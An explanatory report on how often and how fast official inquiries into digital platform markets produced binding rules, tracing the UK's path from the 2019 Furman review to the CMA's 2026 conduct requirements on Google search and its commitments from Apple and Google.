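# How often digital market inquiries have turned into binding rules, and how fast

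## What these inquiries are and how their results are counted

A digital market inquiry is an official investigation of an online market that ends in a published report. From about 2018 on, governments, legislatures and competition authorities (the agencies that police monopolies, cartels and mergers) carried out dozens of them. Most examined large online platforms, which are services that bring different groups of users together, such as search engines, social networks, app stores and marketplaces. Many of the best-known reports recommended ex ante rules, which set out in advance what a firm must or must not do, so that an authority doesn't first have to prove the firm broke competition law. Eleven inquiries published in nine jurisdictions between 2019 and 2024 provide evidence of how often such recommendations became law and how long that took. This evidence has some relevance to artificial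 intelligence, where some governments have chosen study-first governance, in which they commission an inquiry and hold back binding rules until it has reported.

### Why platforms drew inquiries

*Unlocking digital competition* (2019), usually called the Furman review, is one of the fullest early accounts of the problem. It is the report of the UK's Digital Competition Expert Panel, five experts whom the government appointed in September 2018 under Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist. According to the review, a platform is expensive to build, but an extra user costs next to nothing to serve, so average costs keep falling as the platform grows. Network effects also favour large platforms. A messaging service becomes more useful to each user as more people join (a direct network effect), and a marketplace becomes more useful to buyers as more sellers join, and to sellers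 as more buyers join (an indirect one). A service with many users can also use their data to improve and attract more users, while better-targeted advertising brings in money to reinvest. Past a certain size, these forces can tip a market, so that one firm takes most of it and newcomers stay away.

The panel did not think tipping was inevitable, because network effects weaken when users switch easily or use several services at once. But in practice, defaults, tied products and the prospect of losing photos or seller ratings keep people from switching. The panel cited a reported $1 billion payment by Google to Apple to remain the iPhone's default search engine. Its evidence on data was more mixed. One analysis of Netflix suggested that the value of extra data can fall off quickly, but the panel still judged data a material barrier to entry.

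Competition law already covered much of this conduct, but the panel complained that authorities had used it rarely and that cases had moved too slowly for markets that can tip before a decision arrives. Over ten years the five largest firms had made more than 400 acquisitions, and no authority anywhere had blocked one. The European Commission did take three infringement decisions against Google between June 2017 and March 2019 (Dunne, 2022, *Pro-competition Regulation in the Digital Economy*). But according to the *Digital platform services inquiry* (2025), the last of 14 platform reports by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), a platform can respond to enforcement by changing its conduct and causing similar harm by other means.

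In *Developing international perspectives on digital competition policy*, Ennis and Fletcher call 2019 the turning point. At the start of that year the debate was about reforming competition law, but by July experts on both sides of the Atlantic were calling for ex ante regulation. Fletcher had sat on the Furman panel.

### Kinds of inquiry and their powers

Inquiries differ in whether they can compel firms to hand over information, and in whether they can order anything at the end.

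In an expert review, a government appoints outsiders to advise it. The Furman panel drew on written evidence from more than 60 experts and stakeholders and on 11 round tables. In March 2018, EU Competition Commissioner Margrethe Vestager appointed three academics as special advisers for one year, according to the law firm Skadden's *Competition Policy for the Digital Era* (2019). Germany's "Competition Law 4.0" commission had twelve members, including a federal judge and three members of parliament. Its chairs, Schallbruch, Schweitzer and Wambach (2019), describe its task as advising on EU competition law, so it was writing largely for legislators in Brussels. Governments also do this kind of work inside a ministry or through a committee of officials and lawyers. The Japanese, Indian and Brazilian reports in the sample were produced this way, and they too could only make recommendations.

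In a market study, a competition authority can compel information but can usually only recommend changes. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must complete a study within 12 months. It used its statutory powers throughout its study of digital advertising, according to *CMA publishes final report on online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020) by the technology law society SCL. Such powers help an authority quantify market power. The CMA estimated that Google earned £1.7 billion more profit in the UK in 2018 than it would have at a benchmark rate of return.

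A market study is a weaker tool in Australia. Naismith and Mullen (2022), in *Market Studies*, explain that the ACCC cannot compel information in a market study that it starts itself. It can do so only in a ministerially directed inquiry, which the Treasurer orders or approves. The Treasurer sets the terms of reference but may not interfere once the work has begun. The statute calls this a "price inquiry", although the terms of reference for the 2017 inquiry into digital platforms contained neither the word "price" nor the word "cost". The ACCC could only make recommendations in that inquiry, though it issued around 60 statutory notices demanding documents, according to the Australian Government's *Release of the ACCC Digital Platforms Report* (2019), and received more than 180 public submissions.

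A legislative investigation, such as the US House of Representatives' antitrust inquiry of 2020, uses the powers of a parliamentary committee. Committee members can question witnesses and later introduce bills, but their report does not itself change the law.

Some authorities can impose remedies without legislation. In the UK, the CMA can do so by order at the end of a market investigation, which goes deeper than a market study. South Africa's competition authority has a comparable power, and its inquiry is the only one of the eleven that carried it. Current guidance from the CMA (2026) allows 18 months for a market investigation, extendable by six, and another six months to put remedies in place, extendable by four. The whole process can therefore take up to 34 months, excluding trials of remedies and court appeals.

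In July 2020 the CMA found that digital advertising met the legal test for a market investigation, but it declined to open one and left the matter to government and legislation, according to the legal publisher Chambers' *Conclusions from the CMA's market study into online platforms and digital advertising*. If it had opened an investigation that month, the CMA would have had to make any orders by about May 2023 under the timetable above.

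### From a report to a binding rule

A binding rule here means a legal obligation that is in force, applies to at least one identifiable platform, and carries a penalty or order for breach. Bills, voluntary codes, and statutes that only give a regulator the power to make rules later do not count. Neither do commitments, which are promises by firms to change their conduct in place of an imposed rule.

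This strict definition measures law rather than behaviour. UK ministers gave a reason to insist on enforceability in *Government response to CMA digital advertising market study* (2020), where they concluded that a code without enforcement would give platforms too little incentive to comply. Naismith and Mullen report that two years after the ACCC began a market study of cattle and beef in Australia, the industry had not acted on most of its recommendations. But winemakers made what the ACCC judged significant efforts to strengthen their voluntary code after it criticised them, and a count of binding rules would miss that improvement.

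Between a report and the first use of a rule there are usually eight stages:

1. Government response: ministers announce which recommendations they accept. The UK response to the advertising study came almost five months after the report.
2. Consultation: officials ask firms and the public about the design. Australia did some of this first, with 12 weeks of consultation before its response to the ACCC's 2019 report.
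3. Bill: the government or a legislator puts a draft law before the legislature.
4. Enactment: the bill becomes law.
5. Commencement: the law takes effect, sometimes well after enactment.
6. Designation: an authority formally decides that a particular firm or service falls under the rules.
7. Obligation: a specific duty begins to apply to that firm.
8. First enforcement: an authority or court finds a breach, or orders the firm to comply.

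The stages after enactment get less news coverage and are easy to overlook. The Furman panel proposed a code of conduct only for firms with strategic market status (SMS), a designation for companies with enduring market power over an important bottleneck. A statute on that model binds no platform when it passes, because the regulator must first designate a firm and then write a conduct requirement, the UK name for an obligation on an SMS firm. Other laws set out the duties in the statute itself, so designation is enough to trigger them. An authority that can order remedies goes almost directly from its report to stage seven.

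### Three lags and two counts

All the lags start on the day the final report became public:

- the lag to enactment ends when a law that carries out the proposal passes;
- the lag to the first obligation ends when a binding rule first applies to an identifiable platform;
- the lag to the first enforcement decision ends with the first formal decision that enforces that rule against a platform.

The difference between the first two lags is the time that designation and rule-writing add after enactment. When an authority issues its own orders, there is no enactment, so only the second and third lags apply.

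Publication is a better starting point than delivery to a minister, since nobody outside government can act on an unpublished report. The gap between the two dates is small in any case. The ACCC delivered its first platforms report on 30 June 2019, according to the chronology in Australian Competition Law's *Inquiry into digital platforms*, and it became public on 26 July. Its regulatory reform report went to the Treasurer on 30 September 2022 and, according to the ACCC (2022), became public on 11 November.

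The lags also leave out the time spent on the inquiry itself, which is a larger omission. The Furman panel took about six months and published its report on 13 March 2019. The EU advisers took a year, ending on 4 April 2019, the date given in the law firm CMS's *European Commission publishes report on competition policy for the digital era*. The German commission also took about a year and presented its report on 9 September 2019, the day the industry association Bitkom (2019) responded to it. The ACCC's first inquiry ran for about 19 months after the government ordered it in December 2017. The full delay from a study-first policy includes these months as well as the lags.

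An inquiry that has produced no binding rule is a censored case, meaning that its lag is known only to exceed the time elapsed so far. Dropping such cases from an average would make the process look faster than it is, because the average would leave out the slowest inquiries. The inquiries have also had different amounts of time to produce rules. By early December 2026, the Furman review was more than seven and a half years old, while Brazil's report, which the ACCC dates to October 2024, was just over two years old.

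Success can be counted strictly or loosely. On the strict count, an inquiry succeeds if its central proposal for platforms binds someone. The Furman review's central proposal is a code of conduct, backed by a new digital markets unit. *A new competition framework for the digital economy* (Schallbruch, Schweitzer and Wambach, 2019), the German commission's report, centres on an EU regulation for dominant platforms that would ban unjustified self-preferencing (a platform favouring its own products over those of rivals that depend on it). The 2022 Australian report's central proposal is a set of codes for designated platforms, each written for one type of service, as the ACCC explained at its release. The EU advisers are harder to score because they wrote mainly about how to apply existing competition law to platforms, data and mergers.

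The loose count includes an inquiry if any rule it recommended is in force. Long reports meet this test more easily. The ACCC's 2019 report made 23 recommendations, on privacy and media law as well as competition, and needs only one of them to be in force to be counted. Neither count proves that the inquiry caused the rule, which a government might have adopted anyway.

### The eleven inquiries and how they were chosen

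| Inquiry | Kind | Report published |
|---|---|---|
| Furman review, UK | Expert review | 13 March 2019 |
| Special advisers' report, EU | Expert review | 4 April 2019 |
| ACCC digital platforms inquiry, Australia | Ministerially directed inquiry | 26 July 2019 |
| Competition Law 4.0 commission, Germany | Expert review | 9 September 2019 |
| CMA digital advertising study, UK | Market study | 1 July 2020 |
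| House antitrust report, US | Legislative investigation | 2020 |
| ACCC regulatory reform report, Australia | Ministerially directed inquiry | 11 November 2022 |
| Mobile ecosystem report, Japan | Government review | 2023 |
| Online intermediation platforms inquiry, South Africa | Inquiry that can order remedies | 2023 |
| Digital competition law committee, India | Government review | 2024 |
| Finance ministry report, Brazil | Government review | October 2024 |

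The ACCC's 2022 report is formally the fifth interim report of a five-year inquiry. It has its own row because it contains the complete proposal for a new regime, and its lag runs from its own publication date.

The table includes inquiries that were official, reported between 2019 and 2024, recommended or ordered changes in how the law treats large platforms, and became prominent in the later policy debate. The first condition excludes the University of Chicago's Stigler Committee, whose 2019 report was as widely read as most of those in the table. The last condition is a matter of judgement, and it favours inquiries that led to legislation, because accounts of a new statute mention the report behind it, while a report that a ministry shelved gets little later attention. A success rate computed from these inquiries will therefore probably be too high.

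Chicago Booth's *World Reports on Digital Markets* gives some idea of what the sample is missing. It lists 47 distinct titles, only five of which are in the sample. Many of the others are working papers or guidelines that never asked for new rules, so the catalogue cannot be used to calculate a corrected rate. Lancieri and Sakowski's *Competition in Digital Markets* reviewed 21 reports by 17 authorities and expert panels. According to the summary in ProMarket's *Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), only four of the 21 discussed in detail whether a new digital authority was needed. Ambitious proposals like Furman's were the exception at the time, but they are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

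Some omissions have the opposite effect. A report for the German economics ministry, dated 4 September 2018, falls just before the sample begins. A post from the time, Wolters Kluwer's *Germany publishes report on modernizing the law on abuse of market power*, described it as the expected starting point for the next German reform.

The eleven inquiries are also not independent of one another. The Furman panel recommended the CMA's advertising study, and both asked for a digital markets unit with a code for firms with strategic market status, so a single UK statute could count as a success for both. The ACCC's 2022 report grew out of its 2019 one. Heike Schweitzer was one of the three EU advisers and co-chaired the German commission, which reported five months later.

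## The United Kingdom, 2018 to 2024: from the Furman review to an Act of Parliament

The UK took just over five years and two months to turn the Furman review into an Act of Parliament. Most of that time passed before Parliament had a bill to debate. The government waited for two more expert reports and held a public consultation, although the central proposal changed fairly little after March 2019.

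### What the Furman panel proposed

The panel rejected two opposing views of digital platforms. One was that they are natural monopolies, like electricity grids, and need the same kind of regulation. The other was that competition was already adequate. The Digital Competition Expert Panel thought that competition was possible but needed help, and it preferred targeted rules to breaking companies up. It proposed a digital markets unit with three functions:

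- write and enforce a code of conduct for firms with strategic market status (SMS);
- promote data mobility and open standards, so that people can take their data to a rival service or reach users on another network;
- require data openness, meaning that a large firm gives rivals access to non-personal or anonymised data, where milder measures would not let them compete.

The panel's model for data mobility was Open Banking, which required the UK's largest banks to let customers share account data with other providers. The panel wanted the unit to seek cooperation first, but it didn't trust a purely voluntary scheme, since a platform has little reason to agree to a standard that helps its users leave. It left open whether the unit should be part of the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom or a new body.

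The panel also wanted to change merger law. The CMA could block a merger only if it thought a substantial loss of competition more likely than not. Suppose a platform wants to buy a start-up with a 30% chance of becoming a serious rival, that such a rival would be worth £1 billion to consumers, and that the merger would save £50 million. Under that test, the CMA would have to allow the merger, because 30% is less than half. Under the panel's "balance of harms" test, the CMA would compare an expected loss of £300 million with a gain of £50 million, and block it. The panel also wanted SMS firms to tell the CMA about all their planned acquisitions.

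The panel also recommended that the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the specialist court for these cases, review the CMA's antitrust decisions under a standard closer to judicial review, checking whether they were reasonable and properly made. The change was meant partly to avoid undue delay.

The panel concluded that the CMA's existing market investigation powers could not do the unit's job alone, because the resulting orders are "largely static" and the CMA cannot revise them as technology changes. But it suggested that the CMA could use these powers to begin work on codes of conduct or data mobility while ministers prepared a law. The new unit could then take over the remedies and update them.

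Philip Hammond, the chancellor who had commissioned the review, supported its recommendations in principle, according to Freshfields' *Furman inquiry UK Digital Competition Expert Panel calls for regulatory changes*. The government did not formally accept all six strategic recommendations until the Budget of 11 March 2020, almost a year after the review was published. In that time, the UK changed prime minister and held a general election. The CMA also began the digital advertising study that the panel had recommended, partly to inform the government's response.

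### The CMA's advertising study and its remedies

The CMA launched that study on 3 July 2019 and published its final report on 1 July 2020. According to the CMA's *Online platforms and digital advertising* (2020), advertisers spent about £14 billion on digital advertising in the UK in 2019, and about 80% of it went to Google and Facebook. Google had more than 90% of the £7.3 billion search advertising market. Facebook had more than half of the £5.5 billion market for display advertising, which is images and videos shown beside other content.

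The £14 billion, about £500 per household, is the whole cost of digital advertising. Firms pass this cost on in the prices of hotels, insurance and other goods, and much of it would remain in a competitive market. The excess profits give a rough idea of the overcharge. The UK government cited a CMA estimate of £650 million for Facebook in 2018, which together with Google's £1.7 billion comes to about £84 per household. That figure leaves out lost innovation, which the CMA thought was probably the largest harm.

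The CMA also found that Google charged 30–40% more than Microsoft's Bing for comparable search terms, and that Facebook's annual revenue per UK user rose from under £5 in 2011 to over £50 in 2019. Both firms earned well above a fair return for many years. In 2018 Google's return on capital was over 40% and Facebook's about 50%, when investors would have needed about 9%. These sustained returns are harder to explain than the rise in Facebook's revenue per user, part of which could be due to a better product.

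The CMA proposed a code of conduct to limit how a powerful firm could use its position, and "pro-competitive interventions" to tackle the sources of its power.

| Proposed remedy | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Each SMS firm follows principles on fair trading, open choices, and trust and transparency, with fines for breach |
| Limits on defaults | The unit restricts Google's ability to secure default positions on devices and browsers, and the payments for them |
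| Choice screens | Users choose a search engine from a screen whose design the unit can approve |
| Search data | Google gives rival search engines data on queries and clicks, without personal data |
| Social media interoperability | Facebook lets users of other platforms find their contacts and post across services |
| Choice over personalised advertising | Platforms offer a basic service without it |
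| "Fairness by Design" duty | Platforms design and test their settings so that users can make informed choices about their data |
| Separation in advertising technology | Google separates the system that selects adverts for publishers' pages from the tools that buy adverts, through internal firewalls or a sale |
| Access to advertising space | A platform offers important space, such as YouTube's, through rival buying tools on reasonable terms |
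| Fee transparency | Intermediaries disclose their fees to their clients, and the unit may publish average rates |
| Transaction ID | A common identifier lets buyers and sellers trace an advert through the chain of intermediaries |
| Independent verification | Google and Facebook let advertisers check for themselves how their adverts ran |
| Data separation | A platform may not combine certain data from its different services |
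| Common user ID | Firms attach a secure shared identifier to their own data |
| Third-party data access | Platforms share certain categories of data with other firms |
| Consumer data mobility | Users can pass the data that a platform holds on them to other firms |

The code was the firmest of these proposals. The CMA wanted the unit to be able to suspend, block or reverse an SMS firm's decisions. It favoured broad principles, tailored to each firm, over detailed rules that could soon go out of date.

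For most of the other remedies, the CMA asked Parliament only for the power to impose them. It thought the unit might prefer to see how well the code worked before trying a remedy as drastic as separation, and it doubted whether the UK could force a sale of Google's advertising businesses on its own. It also advised against requiring Facebook to open all its content to other networks. Hausfeld's *Festina lente (make haste, slowly)* warned that this staged approach would give platforms considerable scope to influence the codes, and that meaningful intervention might be years away.

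### Why the CMA asked for a law

The CMA could have ordered some of these remedies itself after a market investigation. To open one, it needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition, and its board must decide that an investigation is appropriate. The CMA found that it had such grounds for general search, social media and open display advertising, in which publishers such as newspapers sell space through real-time auctions. In December 2019 it consulted on its plan not to investigate any of them, which it called "a finely balanced judgement".

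At that stage the CMA gave three reasons. The government had committed to reform, the UK might struggle to impose structural changes on global firms alone, and it still had a lot to learn about the problems and the right remedies. By July 2020 the CMA mainly argued that the remedies needed a permanent regulator. The code and the other interventions would affect one another, so someone had to monitor, test and amend them together, which one-off orders would not allow.

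The CMA also thought that a parallel investigation might interfere with the design of the new law. It took the government's acceptance of the Furman review as evidence that a law was coming, and it didn't want to burden firms or its own staff with a large new case during the COVID-19 pandemic. But it promised to consider an investigation if ministers failed to legislate "in good time".

Many respondents to the consultation disagreed. According to the CMA's *Appendix B*, 31 of the 77 responses addressed the question. Of these, 21 wanted an investigation, eight agreed with the CMA and two were neutral. The respondents were not a neutral sample, because nine of the 11 calls for an investigation of open display advertising came from news publishers, who stood to gain from one, and Google and Facebook did not comment on the point.

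The best objection came from the Competition Law Forum, a group at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. It argued that the CMA could investigate and advise ministers at the same time, and that an investigation would improve its advice. The forum did not accept the global nature of the problem as a reason not to investigate, since a code of conduct would need international coordination too. It cited a precedent from 2011, when the UK's competition authorities opened an investigation of the audit market alongside an EU reform process. The Furman panel had proposed much the same combination.

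News publishers were more worried about time. DMG Media, publisher of the *Daily Mail*, feared that regulation would arrive too late to save the news industry. According to the CMA, News UK expected an investigation to last until at least early 2022, by which time the CMA would know whether the government had kept its promise. It argued that the CMA could then take any new regime into account when choosing remedies, or would have a stronger case for using its own powers if there was none.

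Barclays countered that market investigations are slow too, and the British Brands Group thought a code should cover more than digital advertising.

### What an investigation could have delivered

An investigation opened on 1 July 2020 would have had to produce orders by July 2022 under the normal time limits described in the previous section, or by May 2023 with every extension. The Act received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval of a bill, on 24 May 2024, nearly 23 months after the normal deadline and almost 13 months after the extended one.

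Litigation could have reduced this advantage. In November 2022 the CMA did open an investigation into mobile browsers and cloud gaming. Apple argued that the CMA had missed a legal deadline to open it, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal agreed in March 2023. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling eight months later. Google and Facebook had at least as much reason to go to court over search or advertising, though the 2024 Act also gave firms ways to challenge decisions.

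The CMA accepted that it could introduce some of its proposed interventions through orders. Choice screens, limits on default payments and access to search data look like the best candidates, because each is a defined obligation on one firm. There were also precedents for broader remedies. The Digital Competition Expert Panel noted that the markets regime had underpinned both Open Banking and an enforceable code for supermarkets' dealings with their suppliers.

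The CMA would have found it much harder to use a market investigation order to maintain a flexible code covering everything that Google or Facebook did in a market. Enforcement was also weaker, because at the time the CMA had to go to court if a firm disobeyed such an order and could not fine the firm itself. An investigation of search or advertising would also not have covered app stores or online marketplaces.

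The CMA was right that orders could not replace the new regime, but this was a weak reason not to use them in the meantime. Its stronger reasons were the pandemic and its limited staff. It also had some reason for optimism, because ministers had accepted the whole Furman programme four months earlier. But the law came late, and the CMA never used its fallback in search, social media or display advertising before the Act passed.

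### From accepted proposal to bill

| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2019 | Furman review | – |
| 3 July 2019 | CMA launches advertising study | 3.7 |
| 11 March 2020 | Government accepts Furman recommendations | 8.3 |
| 1 July 2020 | CMA final report | 3.7 |
| 27 November 2020 | Government response to CMA | 4.9 |
| 8 December 2020 | Digital Markets Taskforce advice | 0.4 |
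| 7 April 2021 | Digital Markets Unit opens without new powers | 4.0 |
| 20 July 2021 | Consultation begins | 3.4 |
| 6 May 2022 | Government response to consultation | 9.5 |
| 25 April 2023 | Bill introduced | 11.6 |
| 24 May 2024 | Royal Assent | 13.0 |

Parliament passed the Act about 62 months after the Furman review and 47 months after the CMA's final report. The bill was before Parliament for only 13 of those months.

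The pandemic explains some of the delay in 2020. In its March Budget, the government had asked for a Digital Markets Taskforce to report within six months. The CMA led the taskforce, working with Ofcom and the data protection regulator, and the pandemic pushed its deadline back to the end of the year. In its November response, the government accepted the code and the unit but agreed to the pro-competitive interventions only "in principle", because it wanted more work on their benefits, risks and side effects. It promised to set up the unit from April 2021 and consult in early 2021, but it set no date for legislation, promising it only "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

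The Digital Markets Taskforce's *A new pro-competition regime for digital markets* (2020) filled in much of the missing design. It recommended giving SMS to a firm with substantial, entrenched market power in at least one digital activity, if that power put the firm in a strategic position, meaning that the effects of its power would be especially widespread or significant. This test replaced Furman's looser idea of a bottleneck. The CMA's study had covered only platforms funded by advertising, while the taskforce also looked at those that charge for transactions, such as app stores and marketplaces. Its findings on these were less detailed because it had no power to demand evidence.

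The taskforce proposed a regime with three parts: a code for each SMS firm, pro-competitive interventions, and closer scrutiny of SMS firms' mergers. It believed the government now had enough information to draft a law, and it urged ministers to move quickly.

Ministers took about another 28 months to introduce a bill. The Digital Markets Unit opened inside the CMA on schedule in April 2021, but it could only prepare, because it had no power to designate a firm or impose a code. The consultation that ministers had promised for early 2021 came out in July. It was published by DCMS (2021), then the department for digital policy, and its contents closely follow the taskforce's advice, with parts on the unit, SMS, the code, pro-competitive interventions and mergers. A call for evidence in 2020 had already covered most of these questions. A government does need to consult on powers this large,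 but this round took more than nine months from opening to response, and the public could comment only in the first ten weeks or so.

The longest delay before the bill reached Parliament was mainly political, and none of it came from new evidence about platforms. Four days after its response of May 2022, the government promised only a draft bill in the Queen's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. A draft is for scrutiny and cannot become law until ministers introduce a full version. Boris Johnson resigned as prime minister that summer, Liz Truss lasted seven weeks, and Rishi Sunak took over in October. The new government committed to a full bill in November and introduced the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill the following April.

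### What changed in Parliament

The Act kept the core of the proposal. The CMA can designate firms as having SMS and impose conduct requirements on them, which replaced the code. These requirements must serve one of three objectives: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The objectives are almost word for word those in the CMA's 2020 study. The Act also allows pro-competitive interventions and requires SMS firms to report certain mergers before completing them. But it left out the Furman panel's balance of harms test, so the standard for blocking a merger did not change.

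Parliament argued mainly about how easily a firm could resist the CMA. As introduced, the bill let firms challenge the CMA's decisions about SMS firms, including fines, only on judicial review principles. Under these, the tribunal asks whether the CMA acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, and doesn't replace the CMA's judgement with its own. In November 2023 ministers amended the bill to allow appeals "on the merits" against fines, in which the tribunal can decide for itself whether a fine is justified and how large it should be. Other decisions, including designations and conduct requirements, stayed under judicial review. Critics feared that a firm would use an appeal against a fine to reopen the finding that it had broken a rule.

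Ministers also added an explicit proportionality test, so the CMA may impose a conduct requirement only if it considers the requirement proportionate to one of the three objectives. They called this a clarification, which was partly true, because public authorities already have to act proportionately when they interfere with property rights, and the Digital Markets Taskforce had made proportionality a design principle. But putting the test in the statute gives firms a clearer basis for a legal challenge. A third amendment reworded the defence for conduct that benefits users. A firm originally had to prove that its conduct was "indispensable" to the benefits. It now has to prove that the benefits could not be realised without the conduct, which seems little different.

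The House of Lords voted in March 2024 to reverse the changes on fines, proportionality and the benefits defence, and the Commons restored them on 30 April. The bill also covered consumer law, and the two houses were still arguing about ticket resale when Sunak called a general election on 22 May. Bills lapse if they have not passed when Parliament closes for an election, so the parties had two days to settle what remained. The Lords gave way, and the bill received Royal Assent on 24 May, the day the session ended.

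## The United Kingdom since 2025: what the new powers have required

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act did not bind any platform when it passed. The CMA imposed the first conduct requirement, on Google, just over two years later, on 3 June 2026. The requirement lets publishers keep their content out of the AI-generated answers in Google search. Those answers did not exist when the CMA studied digital advertising in 2020, and few of the remedies it proposed in that study are in force.

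### From investigation to enforceable rule

The CMA received its new powers on 1 January 2025. Before it can regulate a firm, it has to investigate whether the firm has SMS in a particular digital activity, such as general search. It has nine months to decide, during which it consults on a proposed decision. According to the CMA's *Apple investigation notice*, it can add up to three months for special reasons, or wait until it receives information that someone has wrongly withheld. A designation lasts five years. It isn't a finding of wrongdoing and imposes no immediate requirements.

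Next, the CMA drafts conduct requirements and consults on them. It can impose one at any time after designation, so this stage has no deadline like the nine-month limit. Each requirement must pursue at least one of the Act's three objectives, be one of a fixed list of permitted types and be proportionate. The firm then has a set period to comply and must report regularly on its compliance. If the CMA finds a breach, it can order the firm to comply and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

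Google search was the first case to go through these steps. The dates up to January 2026 come from the CMA's case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*.

| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2024 | Royal Assent | – |
| 1 January 2025 | Powers take effect | 7.3 |
| 14 January 2025 | CMA opens investigation | 0.4 |
| 10 October 2025 | CMA designates Google | 8.9 |
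| 28 January 2026 | CMA proposes four requirements | 3.6 |
| 3 June 2026 | CMA imposes publisher requirement | 4.2 |
| 17 June 2026 | CMA imposes fair ranking and data portability requirements | 0.5 |

The first requirement came about 87 months after the Furman review and 71 months after the CMA's study. The new powers had become law 62 months after the review and 47 months after the study, so the later stages took about 24 more months.

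Google didn't have to change everything on 3 June, however. It has nine months, until early March 2027, to carry out the publisher requirement in full, and six months, until about 17 December 2026, for fair ranking. Measuring the lags to the December deadline would make each about six and a half months longer.

### What Google must do in search

The publisher requirement covers anyone who puts content on the web, from newspapers to small businesses. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI. Google must also attribute that content clearly, explain how it uses the content, and give publishers figures on how people engage with it in AI features. The controls apply to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's results. After the consultation, the CMA added a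 right to opt out of fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing AI model.

The requirement doesn't make Google pay publishers. The CMA expects publishers to strike better deals once they can withhold their content, which seems plausible for a large news group but less so for a small site that Google can easily replace. In early 2026 the CMA planned to wait a year after the controls were in place before considering fair payment terms, according to *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, an article by the London law firm Macfarlanes. If Google takes the full nine months it has to put the controls in place, that year ends in March 2028. But in June 2026 the CMA said it would act sooner if necessary, because Google had just announced that it would build AI more deeply into search.

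The arrival of AI Overviews gives some support to the CMA's argument in 2020 for a permanent regulator rather than one-off orders.

The second requirement, the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), obliges Google to rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside AI features. Google can't take into account whether a publisher buys adverts from it, and it must judge its own content by the same criteria as everyone else's. It must give publishers at least 15 business days' notice before a significant change that it can explain.

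Google won several concessions on this rule during the consultation:

- The CMA had proposed an independent audit of Google's ranking processes at the outset. It settled for an implementation plan from Google.
- Google wanted an exemption for experiments with new and improved search features. The CMA granted one for new features only, normally for up to six months, and only from the duty to treat Google's own products and those of others alike.
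- The CMA had wanted Google to evaluate how its changes distort other markets. It took on that job itself, and Google must alert it when at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days. Google had suggested the figure of 50.

The last change makes sense because Google is badly placed to judge the harm it does to others, but it also means a ranking change that ruins 20 businesses might not trigger an alert. Giving up the audit looks like a larger loss, because outsiders cannot see how Google ranks results. The CMA can still demand information or commission an expert report if it suspects a problem.

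The third requirement obliges Google to let UK users send their search data to other companies free of charge. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) lists no separate compliance date, and Google may not need one. Google had already built such a tool to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act and had voluntarily offered it in the UK. Macfarlanes point out that the CMA accepted that Google could meet the requirement by keeping that tool available. The requirement stops Google from withdrawing the tool at will, which might persuade other firms to build services that depend on it.

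### The missing fourth rule

In January 2026, the CMA proposed a fourth requirement, which would have made Google show Android and Chrome users a screen to choose their search engine at first use and at least once a year after that. The CMA (2026) revised the plan in September because many people now search with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. Assistants that meet certain criteria could appear on the screen, and every service listed would have to attribute publishers' content fairly. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that the screen would have 12 slots and that Chrome users on desktops and iPhones couldn't skip it.

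The roughly 30 respondents, including DuckDuckGo, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mozilla, disagreed about the assistants. Some told the CMA that an assistant doesn't provide what people expect from a search engine. The consultation closed on 9 October, and the CMA was still analysing the responses in early November, according to Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026, about six and a half years after it first proposed choice screens.

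### Apple's and Google's mobile platforms

The CMA gave Apple and Google strategic market status in mobile platforms on 22 October 2025. The designations cover their operating systems, app distribution, browsers and browser engines (the software that turns code into a web page). Google's designation runs until 22 October 2030 unless the CMA extends or revokes it, according to *CMA names new subcommittee member on Google mobile case after steering consultation* (Wraight, 2026).

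The CMA's first step here was to accept commitments from Apple and Google rather than impose a conduct requirement. It published the firms' proposals in February 2026 and accepted revised versions on 1 April. According to the CMA's *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026), both firms promise to review and rank apps fairly and not to use developers' data to build competing apps. Apple also promises a fair process for developers who ask to connect their products to features of the iPhone.

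A breach of these commitments carries no penalty. In its response to the consultation, the CMA conceded that the main drawback of commitments was a "lack of direct enforcement". The Act allows enforceable commitments only when the CMA is investigating a suspected breach of a conduct requirement or whether to make a pro-competitive intervention. Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, pointed out that a firm must always comply with a commitment made in a breach investigation and that the CMA can fine it if it doesn't. The April commitments came from neither kind of investigation. If Apple broke its commitments, the CMA would have to consult on a conduct requirement and impose it, and could fine Apple only if it then breached that requirement.

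The CMA received 53 responses, 34 of them from individuals and small developers, and most respondents wanted conduct requirements instead of commitments. Many didn't trust Apple and Google to comply, given their past conduct in other countries. The CMA replied that commitments would bring similar results much sooner and free its staff for other work. It can use the same powers to demand information as it would under a formal rule, and it thought the threat of such a rule gave both firms a strong incentive to comply.

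That threat is probably credible for promises this modest. The CMA described the commitments as partly "codifying" what Apple and Google already did, so the firms have to change little to keep them. For the same reason, developers may not gain much beyond better information. Steptoe's *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority Demurs from Imposing Conduct Requirements*, another law firm's commentary, counted the commitments as a win for the CMA, but "just barely". Apple and Google had to send the CMA their first compliance data by the end of September 2026, and the CMA promised a public update before the end of the year.

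Payments are a harder test because they involve far more money. App stores charge commission on many in-app purchases, which developers can avoid by "steering" users to a website to pay. According to mobilegamer.biz's *UK regulators could force Apple and Google to remove steering restrictions*, which quotes the CMA, Apple bans steering in the UK and Google restricts it. The CMA estimates that between 20 million and 30 million people in the UK downloaded an app from Apple's store each month in 2024.

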